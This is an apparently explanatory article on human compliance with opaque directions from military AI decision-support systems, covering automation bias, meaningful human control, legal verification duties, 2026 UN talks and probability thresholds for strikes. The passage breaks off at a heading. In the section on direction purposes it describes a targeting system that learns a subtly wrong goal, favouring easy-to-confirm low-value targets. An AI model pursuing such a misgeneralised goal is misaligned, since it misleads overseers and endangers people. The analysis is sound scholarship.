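# Human Compliance with Unexplained Directions from Military AI Decision-Support Systems

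## What an unexplained machine direction is

A military decision-support system is software that gives people in an armed force analyses, predictions or recommendations, while a human formally makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large volumes of data, which makes their output harder to check. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of an older program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A navigator could redo that calculation by hand, but nobody can redo a large neural network's calculations that way.

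A direction is a system output that specifies what a person should do or what objective to pursue, rather than only providing information. It is opaque when its recipient cannot see how the system arrived at it, what it is for, or both. Soldiers have long acted on orders without knowing the reasons for them, but with a machine direction, there may be no person who knows the reasons.

### What the systems do

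Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sorts the tasks of decision-support systems into indicating, predicting and recommending. One system can do all three.

In the most limited case, software flags an object. For example, it marks a shape in drone footage as a probable vehicle, and an analyst checks it. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, began with this task because the Pentagon's drones had filmed far more than people could watch (over 4 million hours by 2019). Software can go further and nominate targets, for instance by comparing someone's daily movements with those of people already under suspicion. It can also propose a course of action, such as pairing an aircraft with a munition. In the most far-reaching case, it would assign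 the objective itself, such as which ridge to take.

Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that meaningful help from machines in setting overall goals was probably still more an aspiration than a reality, though wargaming software may already shape commanders' goals indirectly. Arguments about machine-set objectives therefore go somewhat beyond what the public record supports.

The best-known systems fall at different points on this scale. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put its user base at about 50,000 people in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Israel's Gospel uses drone footage, intercepts and surveillance data to propose buildings and infrastructure as targets. Lavender,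 also Israeli, gives individual people a risk score based on data such as calling patterns, social-media connections and changes of address, and ranks them for possible attack. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts; Israel maintains that a human must approve every strike. Ukraine's Delta puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and observers on a shared digital map.

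Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once a person has activated it. If it misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system has no effect until a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safety measures for decision support must therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a bad output.

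The boundary between a system that directs a human and one that acts alone is not firm. The American Patriot air-defence system can do either, depending on a setting. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it alone. Policy treats the two cases quite differently. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think this gap rests on a mistaken presumption that such software leaves human judgement intact, when it shapes the choice before the human makes it.

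### Why the recipient cannot see the reasons

Sometimes nobody can trace a system's computation, however much skill or time they have. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call such a system opaque in principle. Its developers did not write the rules that turn input into output. The system formed them from its training data, and its internal layers may have no meaning that a human can identify.

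In other cases, someone could trace how the system reached its direction, but the operator can't when she receives it. She may lack the technical training. Wood and Rebera, building on work by Jenna Burrell, add that even a competent expert may face too many connections to go through, and that a model its developers retrain every few weeks can be obsolete before anyone finishes reviewing it.

Sometimes the reasons exist in plain language, but someone withholds them. A headquarters may know that a set of coordinates came from an informant inside an enemy unit and keep this from the gun line to protect the informant. This practice is much older than AI, but to the operator it looks the same as the other cases.

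The remedy depends on why the direction is unexplained. If the operator lacks time or skill, more time, training or a specialist on call can solve the problem. If the reasons are secret, a person with the right clearance can check them and vouch for them. If no one can understand the computation, people can only study how the system behaves or look for evidence about the target that has not passed through the system.

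That last route is often available. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat. An operator reviews the video, sees that he has no weapon, and dismisses the alert without needing to learn why the software erred. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a targeting analyst who is in an even better position, because each entry on his ranked list comes with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. He can check these details even though the model may be as opaque as any other.

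### How it was made and what it is for

The discussion so far concerns how an output was produced. A recipient may also not know its purpose, and either kind of ignorance can occur without the other. An analyst may not know which pixels led a program to mark a tank but still know why tanks matter. In another case, a planning program whose engineers understand its every step might send an infantry company to hold a crossroads until six in the morning, without the company knowing whether it is there to cover a retreat, to draw fire, or because of an outdated database entry.

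Not knowing the purpose of a direction does the most damage when a system sets objectives, because plans fail and people then have to improvise. Troops who know they are guarding a bridge so that a convoy can cross will leave once the convoy has gone another way, while troops told only to guard the bridge will stay. Armies deal with this through commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end that lets subordinates adapt. When software sets an objective without such a statement, subordinates lack the information they need to adapt.

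The law of armed conflict forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage, and a person who does not know what a strike is meant to achieve cannot do this.

Leaving out a direction's purpose also hides one kind of malfunction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system can learn a subtly wrong goal during training, such as favouring low-value targets that are easy to confirm over high-value targets that are harder to confirm. The targets on its list would be genuine and their coordinates accurate, so only someone who knew the list's purpose would notice that the system had chosen the wrong targets.

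### Compliance, reliance and trust

Researchers who study alarms and warnings distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting when the system signals that action is needed. Reliance is holding back when the system is silent, on the assumption that it would have signalled if action were needed. An air-defence operator complies when she engages whatever the software marks as hostile, and relies on the software when she stops searching the sky because her screen is empty. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) credits the distinction to work by Meyer in 2001 and describes the two as somewhat independent, with different influences on each. One possible reason is that a run of false alarms makes the operator doubt the next alert but gives her no cause to distrust the system's silence.

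Compliance and reliance can both be measured. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an airport study, defines compliance as the share of bags flagged by the aid that the screener also rejected, and reliance as the share of bags cleared by the aid that the screener also cleared. Suppose the air-defence operator receives 50 alerts and treats 45 as real, and receives 200 all-clears and accepts 190. Her compliance is 90 per cent and her reliance is 95 per cent. The two terms describe her behaviour without implying anything about its psychological cause, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* counts as an advantage. Judging whether she is behaving sensibly also requires knowing how often the system is right.

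Automation bias is following a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can mean acting on the machine's errors, as when an analyst approves a strike on a "launcher" that his own video shows to be a water truck. It can also mean missing what the machine missed, as when he overlooks a real launcher because the software put no box around it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research showing that people are more likely to monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable, particularly when it comes with no explanation of its behaviour.

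Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice although it is more reliable than one's own judgement. A battery commander shows it if she overrides the fire-control computer with worse hand calculations. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that in most studies of alarm systems, people did the task themselves more than they should have, and that human and machine together were often worse at telling targets from non-targets than the machine alone. Public worry, however, is mostly about people who trust machines too much. The standard for judging reliance is that a person who is better than the system at telling targets from non-targets should do the job by hand, and anyone else should go with the system, even though it makes mistakes.

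Calibrated trust avoids both faults because it matches how reliable the system is at this task under these conditions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) traces the idea to the late 1980s and to Lee and Moray, who in 1994 described it as a correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) ties that capability to the conditions users actually encounter. A drone analyst with calibrated trust accepts a vehicle classifier's labels over open desert, where testers have measured its performance, but double-checks them over snowy forest, where it is untested.

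### The gun crew

An artillery crew's screen shows four sets of coordinates, numbered in order of priority. It does not show what is at any of them or why they are ranked in that order. The locations are over the horizon, so unlike the operator with the video, the crew cannot look at them. The crew also cannot tell whether an officer has studied the list or just passed it on.

The direction may give the wrong location, identify a clinic as a target, or give a genuine target the wrong priority. The crew can fire, check the direction (with a drone, a map or a second sensor), ask headquarters, or refuse.

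| | If the direction is right | If it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | The shells land in time | Civilians or friendly troops may die, and nobody can undo it |
| Check | Minutes pass, and the target may move or shoot first | The crew may catch the error, if the check can reveal it |
| Ask | The same delay, plus radio traffic that the enemy may detect | Headquarters may cancel the mission, or may know no more than the crew |
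| Refuse | An enemy weapon stays in action, and the crew may face discipline | The crew prevents the harm, and may face discipline anyway |

An unexplained direction leaves the crew without the information it needs to compare firing with refusing. Let *p* be the probability that the direction is right, *B* the benefit of a correct strike and *H* the harm of a mistaken one. Firing is better than refusing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If a mistaken strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, firing is better only when the direction is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

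Suppose a check catches a fraction *d* of errors, never rejects a good target, and reduces the benefit by *c* when the direction was right. Checking is better than firing at once when (1 − *p*)*dH* is greater than *pc*. With *p* at 95 per cent, a check that catches half of all errors, and the same nine-to-one harm, checking is better as long as the delay reduces the strike's value by less than about a quarter. So a quick check can be worthwhile even with a very good system, unless the target is about to fire or flee.

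The crew can do none of this. It cannot see how the system works and has no record of its past performance, so it does not know *p*. It does not know what the targets are for, so it does not know *B* or *H*. (Many people would also refuse to measure dead civilians and destroyed launchers in the same units, and the law does not reduce the question to an expected value.) Somebody has to supply the missing information or explain why the crew can act without it, and there are five main proposals for how to do this.

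One view is that operators must understand a direction before they act on it. This is closely related to meaningful human control, the standard that a human should have enough information, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be their own. Another view is that nobody needs the reasons if the system has a proven record at the same task under the same conditions. A third is that operators should treat the direction like any other order and obey it if a commander with the authority to adopt it has done so, unless it is plainly unlawful. Wood and Rebera rely on operators' trained judgement, character and intuition, which they argue can pick up what no rule or explanation captures. The most radical proposal is that machines should direct soldiers wherever the machines plan and coordinate better than human commanders. Its proponents call these groups minotaur teams, with the machine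 as the head and the humans as the body.

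## The view that operators must understand before they act

If a person must approve every strike, her approval has to be able to make a difference. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, give humans three roles in the use of weapons: catching failures that the machine cannot catch itself, answering for the outcome, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decision to use force. An operator who cannot tell a good direction from a bad one cannot perform the first role, and it is hard to see why she should answer for an error she could not have noticed. This is the main argument against using force on a direction that nobody can understand or verify.

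The gun crew's calculation supports the same conclusion, because checking was worthwhile only if it caught some fraction *d* of errors. A crew that sees only coordinates has a *d* of zero, and ten more minutes looking at the same screen will not raise it. The crew needs information that would look different if the direction were wrong, such as a picture of the site.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a good test record does not remove operators' need to understand, because testing measures average performance and does not identify which outputs are wrong. They add that humans and machines make different mistakes. Researchers in adversarial machine learning have found inputs that a model misreads but a person reads correctly, and in war the enemy tries to cause such errors. An operator who can see the evidence may therefore catch errors that running the software again would repeat.

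The case for requiring operators to understand gets stronger as systems take on more of the work. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an International Committee of the Red Cross report by Arthur Holland Michel that includes the organization's own observations, raises the concern that a single output can merge several steps that people used to take separately. Suppose software detects a vehicle, classifies it, links it to an enemy unit, estimates the number of civilians nearby and picks a weapon. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 90 per cent of the time. When people handled the steps one by one, someone could stop an error at the second step, but a user who gets one merged output can only decide whether to trust the system.

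### Meaningful human control

The usual name for this view, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In 2013 it began to call for such control over individual attacks. It included the word "meaningful" because a person can be present without controlling anything. In its early briefing papers, the organisation asked that operators have information about the target area, the aims of the mission, and why a particular object had been identified as a target. An unexplained direction omits the aims, the reason for the target, or both. The organisation also wanted each attack to start with a deliberate human action, and people to be accountable for the result.

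Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats. One of their premises was that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, is not substantively in control. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but the premise applies equally to bad decision-support systems. They required predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the machine and the context; human judgement in time to intervene; and accountability afterwards.

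These lists of requirements leave open what makes control meaningful. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in 2018, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter in light of those reasons. If there is a reason to spare field hospitals, the system's behaviour must change when a field hospital is there. Their second condition, tracing, requires that one can trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for it.

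The crew's list of four sets of coordinates passes the tracking test if an entry would drop off it once ambulances started arriving at the site. It passes the tracing test if, say, a targeting officer, who need not be in the gun crew, knows how the software picks targets and where it fails, and accepts responsibility for using it. On this account, a strike could be under meaningful human control even if the gunner knew nothing about the target. The most developed version of the theory therefore supports the claim that somebody must understand, which is weaker than the claim that the operator must. It is stricter in another respect, because a fully informed operator does not satisfy it if her objections change nothing and the system therefore still fails to respond to her reasons.

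### The duty to verify a target

The legal argument starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is neither civilian nor specially protected, as hospitals are.

The duty to verify falls on people, though software can inform them. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal determinations and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a program. States negotiating at the UN have provisionally accepted the same principle, in a draft under which humanitarian law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not machines.

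Reading a machine's output is not enough to verify that a target is a military objective. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can become one when troops move in and stop being one when they leave. To verify that a building qualifies today, someone has to check that claim against other evidence. When a system nominates the building, the nomination is the claim, and rereading it or looking up the system's confidence score adds no other evidence.

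The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion based on the duty to assess information from all available sources. It says that relying solely on one system's output to decide that an object is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation".

"Unlikely" allows for exceptions, and probably should. Article 57 does not list acceptable methods of verification, and armies have long fired on instrument readings. A counter-battery radar follows a shell's path back to the gun that fired it, and gunners shoot back without seeing the gun. That reading measures a hostile act using well-understood physics. A score based on how closely a man's phone records resemble those of known fighters is an inference, and the man may have done nothing hostile. Both are machine outputs, but the radar reading has a much better claim to count as verification. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law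 lets people rely on automated tools within limits. They leave open whether reliance on probabilistic advice erodes duties that depend on the context of each attack.

The word "feasible" limits the duty. States have generally taken it to mean what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander with thirty seconds to decide is therefore legally required to do less than one with a day.

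The source of the time pressure matters, though. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. A nuclear missile usually arrives in less than half an hour, and the side under attack cannot change that. When superiors press analysts to keep up with a machine that produces targets faster than people can examine them, the army has created the shortage itself. If that counted as an excuse, an army could reduce its legal duty by buying faster software. Article 57 binds those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, so the better reading is that planners who leave no time for verification have themselves failed to do what was feasible. Amoroso and colleagues go further and conclude that Israel's use of such systems in Gaza breached the duty to take precautions. They rely on *+972 Magazine*'s interviews with anonymous intelligence sources, so their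 conclusion depends on the accuracy of those interviews.

People who hold this view also doubt that AI relieves inherent shortages of time. Advocates of AI hope that detecting missile launches faster will give leaders more time to think. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so leaders would have to verify the alarm, and an opaque output takes longer to verify. If the software saves four minutes but the extra checking takes five, leaders have one minute less to think.

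### When doubt remains

If people do everything feasible and still do not know whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. It does not cover objects with no normal civilian use, such as tanks.

Neither article sets a threshold for doubt. If software puts the probability that a man is a fighter at 85 per cent, and the score is accurate, about 15 of every 100 people with that score are not fighters. Whether this is enough doubt to protect all 100 is a legal and moral question that the software cannot settle. Britain declared on ratifying the Protocol that the rule on persons applies only to substantial doubt, and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Others interpret the rule as also covering lesser doubt.

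The recipient of an opaque direction has not seen the evidence, so she cannot judge how much doubt there is. A strict reading of the presumption would forbid her to fire, but it would also have forbidden most artillery fire of the last century, because gunners rarely see their targets. Gunners fire lawfully when an observer or a headquarters has seen the evidence and resolved the doubt. The presumption therefore seems to require that whoever decides on the attack has done this, and a headquarters that only forwards the machine's list would not meet that requirement.

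The Protocol does not bind the United States, Israel or Turkey, which have not joined it. The ICRC considers the duty to verify a customary rule that applies to all states, but governments disagree about how much of the Protocol has become customary law.

### What the ICRC, SIPRI and Amoroso and colleagues want

The ICRC wants armed forces to design and use these systems so that users can understand an output, challenge it, cross-check it against another source and disregard it, and have time to deliberate. It also wants training to cover the ways an enemy may trick the software. The ICRC points to "tactical patience", the practice of slowing down to reduce civilian casualties, as evidence that speed is not always an advantage. It is most wary of tools that make predictions or recommend actions. It accepts that well-designed software can help commanders take in more of the available information,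 and it does not reject machine learning.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a decision-maker must be able to assess whether the system's reported observations are true, form a considered judgement about its recommendation, estimate what will happen if she acts on it, and filter its advice. They adapted this test from criteria that the ICRC published in 2021 for autonomous weapons. To help decision-makers meet it, they want interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and flag probable over-reliance, an explicit division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure. They would put all this into a binding treaty, but they doubt that the major powers will agree to one. Their second choice is national doctrine and military manuals, which might in time become customary law.

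Blanchard and Bruun of SIPRI share the worry. They write that a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if operators passively approve whatever it recommends. But their recommendations are for governments and contain no test for the operator. They ask states to consider whether decision support needs its own multilateral process, to draw on lessons from the debate over autonomous weapons, and to commission research on the gaps. They think the facts would justify any of three options: adding decision support to the existing talks, starting new ones, or doing neither. In their view, the choice depends on political will.

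States that have joined the Protocol must review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The ICRC argues that this duty covers decision-support software that is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find that states have not yet addressed the question systematically. If the ICRC is right, reviewers could reject a targeting program because its users have no way to check it, before any military buys or uses it.

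### The UN talks in late 2026

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiaries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of governmental experts worked for three years on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

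An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained much that supporters of this view want, including "context-appropriate human judgement and control", understandable interfaces, training in a system's limits and measures against automation bias. The final report kept the principle of human judgement and control but lost some of the detail. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and the final version drops its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement in particular. The idea partly survives in the measures for reducing risk. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described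 these as based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations.

The report went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules but failed. In the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly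 committee a month earlier.

Even a binding version might do little for the gun crew. The 2025 draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Lavender ranks people but does not fire weapons, so the draft appears not to cover it. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates in September that the final wording depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its purpose or main function, so the draft may cover a Patriot battery even when its operator makes every decision. It would probably not cover a program whose users approve each target within seconds, since a click is still human intervention. The talks therefore seem to leave out the kind of system in which human approval is most likely to be a formality. Several of the draft's safeguards would suit decision-support systems as written, but states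 have not agreed to apply them to those systems.

### Two objections

One objection to this view is that soldiers already act on human intelligence they cannot inspect. A crew given coordinates by an informant inside an enemy unit knows as little about him as it would about a neural network, yet few people think the crew must refuse to fire. It is unclear why a machine should have to meet a higher standard.

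Defenders of the view can reply that a handler has met the informant and can ask how he knows what he claims. Intelligence staffs commonly grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of each report, and look for a second source. If the strike goes wrong, investigators can question everyone involved. The gunner knows none of these details, but someone else has judged them. With an opaque model, there may be nobody in the handler's position.

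The reply works, but only by replacing the claim that the person who fires must understand with the weaker claim that somebody with a say in the attack must. It also depends on the human process being as careful as described, which it sometimes is not. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms-procurement office. The databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. Everyone in that chain could have explained their reasoning, but the reasoning was wrong. A check that did not depend on the same outdated records would have helped, and an army can require such a check for both human and machine sources.

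The other objection is that nobody can fully understand a large model. If understanding means following the computation, the rule would ban every system that learns from data. Civilians could die as a result, because the ban would include any system that detects civilians whom a tired analyst would miss.

None of the proposals above requires that much. The ICRC wants users to take account of a system's capabilities and limits in the circumstances of use, which an analyst can do if she knows, for instance, that the classifier confuses water trucks with launchers at dusk. Amoroso and colleagues want users to be able to assess whether the system's claims are true, which she can do by looking at the video.

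However, the weaker standard is also hard to meet. The ICRC itself cites Holland Michel's finding that users face "inherent obstacles" in assessing such systems, and that the obstacles grow as systems become more complex and their tasks harder to define mathematically. Machine-learning systems can also fail in ways that no tester anticipated, so a list of known limits will be incomplete. Experiments on whether explanations from the software help have had mixed results. Independent evidence about the target is therefore the most dependable part of the standard. If a system's conclusions cannot be checked against such evidence, the view implies that the army should not use it to direct fire, however well it performed in tests, though the army could still use it to decide where to send a drone.

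### What the crew should do

On this view, the gun crew should not fire on four sets of coordinates that come with no explanation. It should ask headquarters what the strikes are meant to achieve, what is at each location, and what source other than the software saw it there, and when. A second program that works from the same data does not count as another source. If headquarters answers that a drone operator watched a rocket launcher drive into the second location eight minutes ago, the crew may fire without having seen the footage. If headquarters can only repeat that the system ranked the location second, the crew should send its own drone or hold its fire.

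If rockets are already landing on friendly troops and a radar has traced them to one of the four locations, the crew may fire at that location at once, because the radar trace is separate evidence and there is little time to check further. The trace does not justify firing at the other three locations.

People who hold this view accept that a launcher may escape while operators try to understand a direction, because nobody can undo a strike on a clinic. The view is less helpful to a crew whose system has been right in almost every measured case and whose headquarters has no additional information.

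## The view that a proven record is enough

Suppose testers have found the gun crew's targeting system right in nearly every case, but neither the crew nor headquarters can explain today's list of targets. If somebody has to understand a direction before anyone acts on it, the crew must hold its fire. People who trust test records think this gives up a good weapon for no good reason. They argue that the crew needs to know how often the system is right at this task, and that testers can measure this by comparing its outputs with the facts, even if nobody can explain those outputs.

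### Predicting a system without explaining it

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers must be able to predict a system's behaviour but seldom need to explain it. Soldiers already use many weapons on this basis. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radio signals typical of radar stations, and a ship's close-in gun classifies an object as a threat mainly by its speed and heading. Crews learn in training when such a weapon works and when it fails, without gaining an engineer's knowledge of it.

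Systems that learn from data are harder to predict, but Wood thinks critics ask for the wrong kind of prediction. If an army sends a drone to map an unknown tunnel, nobody can predict exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnel. The same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnel. But people who train with the drone can learn how it responds to particular situations.

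Wood's model is the handler of a combat dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind, yet he predicts its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who can explain what drives dogs in general. Wood says he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including sniffing for food that might be there and for food the dog knows is there. He could describe the second kind to a stranger as faster and more frantic, but the stranger would have nothing to compare it with. Wood therefore wants each opaque system to have a dedicated handler who has trained with it.

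Wood also thinks that requiring explanations can do harm. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software marked the parts of a dog photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky", and then the parts that supported "transverse flute". The two marked pictures looked almost the same. A soldier who saw only the first might take it as a good reason to believe the label. Fuller explanations take time that soldiers may not have. He also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality and, because a system comes with explanations, hand it to people who barely know it. He still wants engineers to have explanations, because these help them find and fix faults.

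The dog comparison works less well for target lists. A handler sees what his dog does and whether it was a mistake, but an analyst who approves a strike on a building may never learn what was inside, and could use the software for years without finding out when it errs. Wood's argument also depends heavily on three assumptions: the armed forces act in good faith, they set their systems to avoid false alarms even if this means missing more real targets, and the systems do not go on learning in the field.

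Most of Wood's examples are weapons carrying out a task that a person has set. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), he argues that people can control even a weapon they cannot call back, by fixing in advance where, when and against what it may operate. Applied to decision support, this would mean using a system only within its tested conditions, meaning the tasks, places, sensors and enemies for which testers have measured its performance. But Wood does not claim that decision support is as easy to control. *Stop Saying "AI"*, which he co-wrote, warns that decision-support software can distort its users' judgement by how it frames their options.

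### Computational reliabilism

The philosophical basis for trusting a record is process reliabilism, an older theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman developed. According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, most people cannot say how they recognise their friends' faces, but they are justified in trusting the result because they are nearly always right.

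Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They named four grounds for trusting a simulation: tests of the program against its specification and against the world, checks that its results hold up when assumptions change, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the theory to machine learning. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time, so nobody has to trace how it produced the output.

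Durán describes reliability as a propensity, meaning how the algorithm would perform over a suitable range of cases. A good test score or past record is only evidence of that propensity. He also looks for evidence in how well the algorithm fits established science and in whether other experts have tested, debated and accepted it.

Durán shows why accuracy is not enough using a program that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported roughly 95 per cent accuracy. When they retrained the program with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original result evidently reflected some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers the program unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted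 science connects these to facial features such as the shape of the mouth.

The same problem could affect software that scores people as likely fighters. Suppose analysts label some people as fighters, and engineers train a program on those people's phone records. The engineers then test it on other people labelled by the same analysts. A score of 95 per cent shows that the program agrees with the analysts. If the analysts tend to mistake fighters' relatives for fighters, the program will repeat the mistake, and the mistake will count as a success in the test. To produce a useful record, testers have to compare the program's results with facts they established in some other way.

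Durán adds that an algorithm may be reliable only in certain settings. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. The vehicle classifier that testers had measured only over desert may likewise be reliable only there.

Durán's theory leaves open how to weigh different kinds of evidence when they conflict. Being right "most of the time" may also be enough to justify a belief but not an artillery strike, because how reliable a system must be before people act on it depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

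### How likely a direction must be to be right

The gun crew's case showed that acting on a direction is better than refusing when the probability *p* that it is right exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of acting on a right direction and *H* is the harm of acting on a wrong one. The crew could not know *p*, which a test record is supposed to supply.

People often make the mistake of taking *p* from a test report. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The probability that a flagged object is hostile also depends on what share of all the objects are hostile, so it may not be 95 per cent.

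If the detector scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile, it flags 95 of the hostile vehicles and 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged vehicles are hostile, so *p* is about 0.16. If half of the vehicles were hostile, the same detector would flag 4,750 hostile vehicles and 250 harmless ones, and *p* would be 0.95.

Bayes' theorem states this in general. If *r* is the share of objects that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile objects the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless objects it flags, then

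*p* = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

In the first case, the detector was right about 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles, or 95 per cent, and 9,405 of those were harmless vehicles it correctly left unflagged. That meets Durán's definition of reliability, but five out of six of its flags were wrong. An army that wants to act on flags needs a record of how often flags are correct, collected where hostile objects are about as common as they will be when the detector is in use.

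Further evidence can raise *p*, and the effect is easiest to calculate using odds. If 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, the odds that a given vehicle is hostile are 1 to 99. A flag is 19 times as likely on a hostile vehicle as on a harmless one (95 per cent against 5), so it raises the odds to 19 to 99. If a separate check that is right 90 per cent of the time on either kind of vehicle confirms the flag, it multiplies the odds by nine, and a second such confirmation multiplies them by nine again.

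| Evidence that the vehicle is hostile | 1 in 100 hostile | 1 in 10 hostile | Half hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag alone | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| Flag and one check | 63% | 95% | 99.4% |
| Flag and two checks | 94% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

With a threshold of 90 per cent, the flag alone is enough only where hostile vehicles are common. Where they are rare, both checks must also support the flag. If the first check contradicts the flag in the rare case, the odds fall by a factor of nine and *p* drops to about 2 per cent.

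These figures assume that the checks fail independently of the detector and of each other. A blurred image that misled the software may also mislead an analyst who looks at it, so her agreement adds much less than the table shows. In the extreme case, where analysts always make the same call as the software, right or wrong, *p* stays at 16 per cent however many of them agree.

An army can also reach the threshold by setting the detector to flag vehicles only on stronger evidence, as Wood assumes it will. A setting that catches only 60 per cent of hostile vehicles but wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 harmless ones gives a *p* of about 0.92, even when only 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile. But the detector then misses about 40 per cent of hostile vehicles, so nobody can treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear.

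The calculation does not determine how bad a mistaken strike is, so someone with the authority to do so has to choose *H*. The legal presumption in favour of civilians may also require a higher threshold than the calculation gives. Even an army that follows the calculation should expect mistakes, about eight if it fires on 100 flags that are each 92 per cent likely to be right. Researchers at West Point have run experiments on a separate question, whether people who know a system's test history use it sensibly.

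### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

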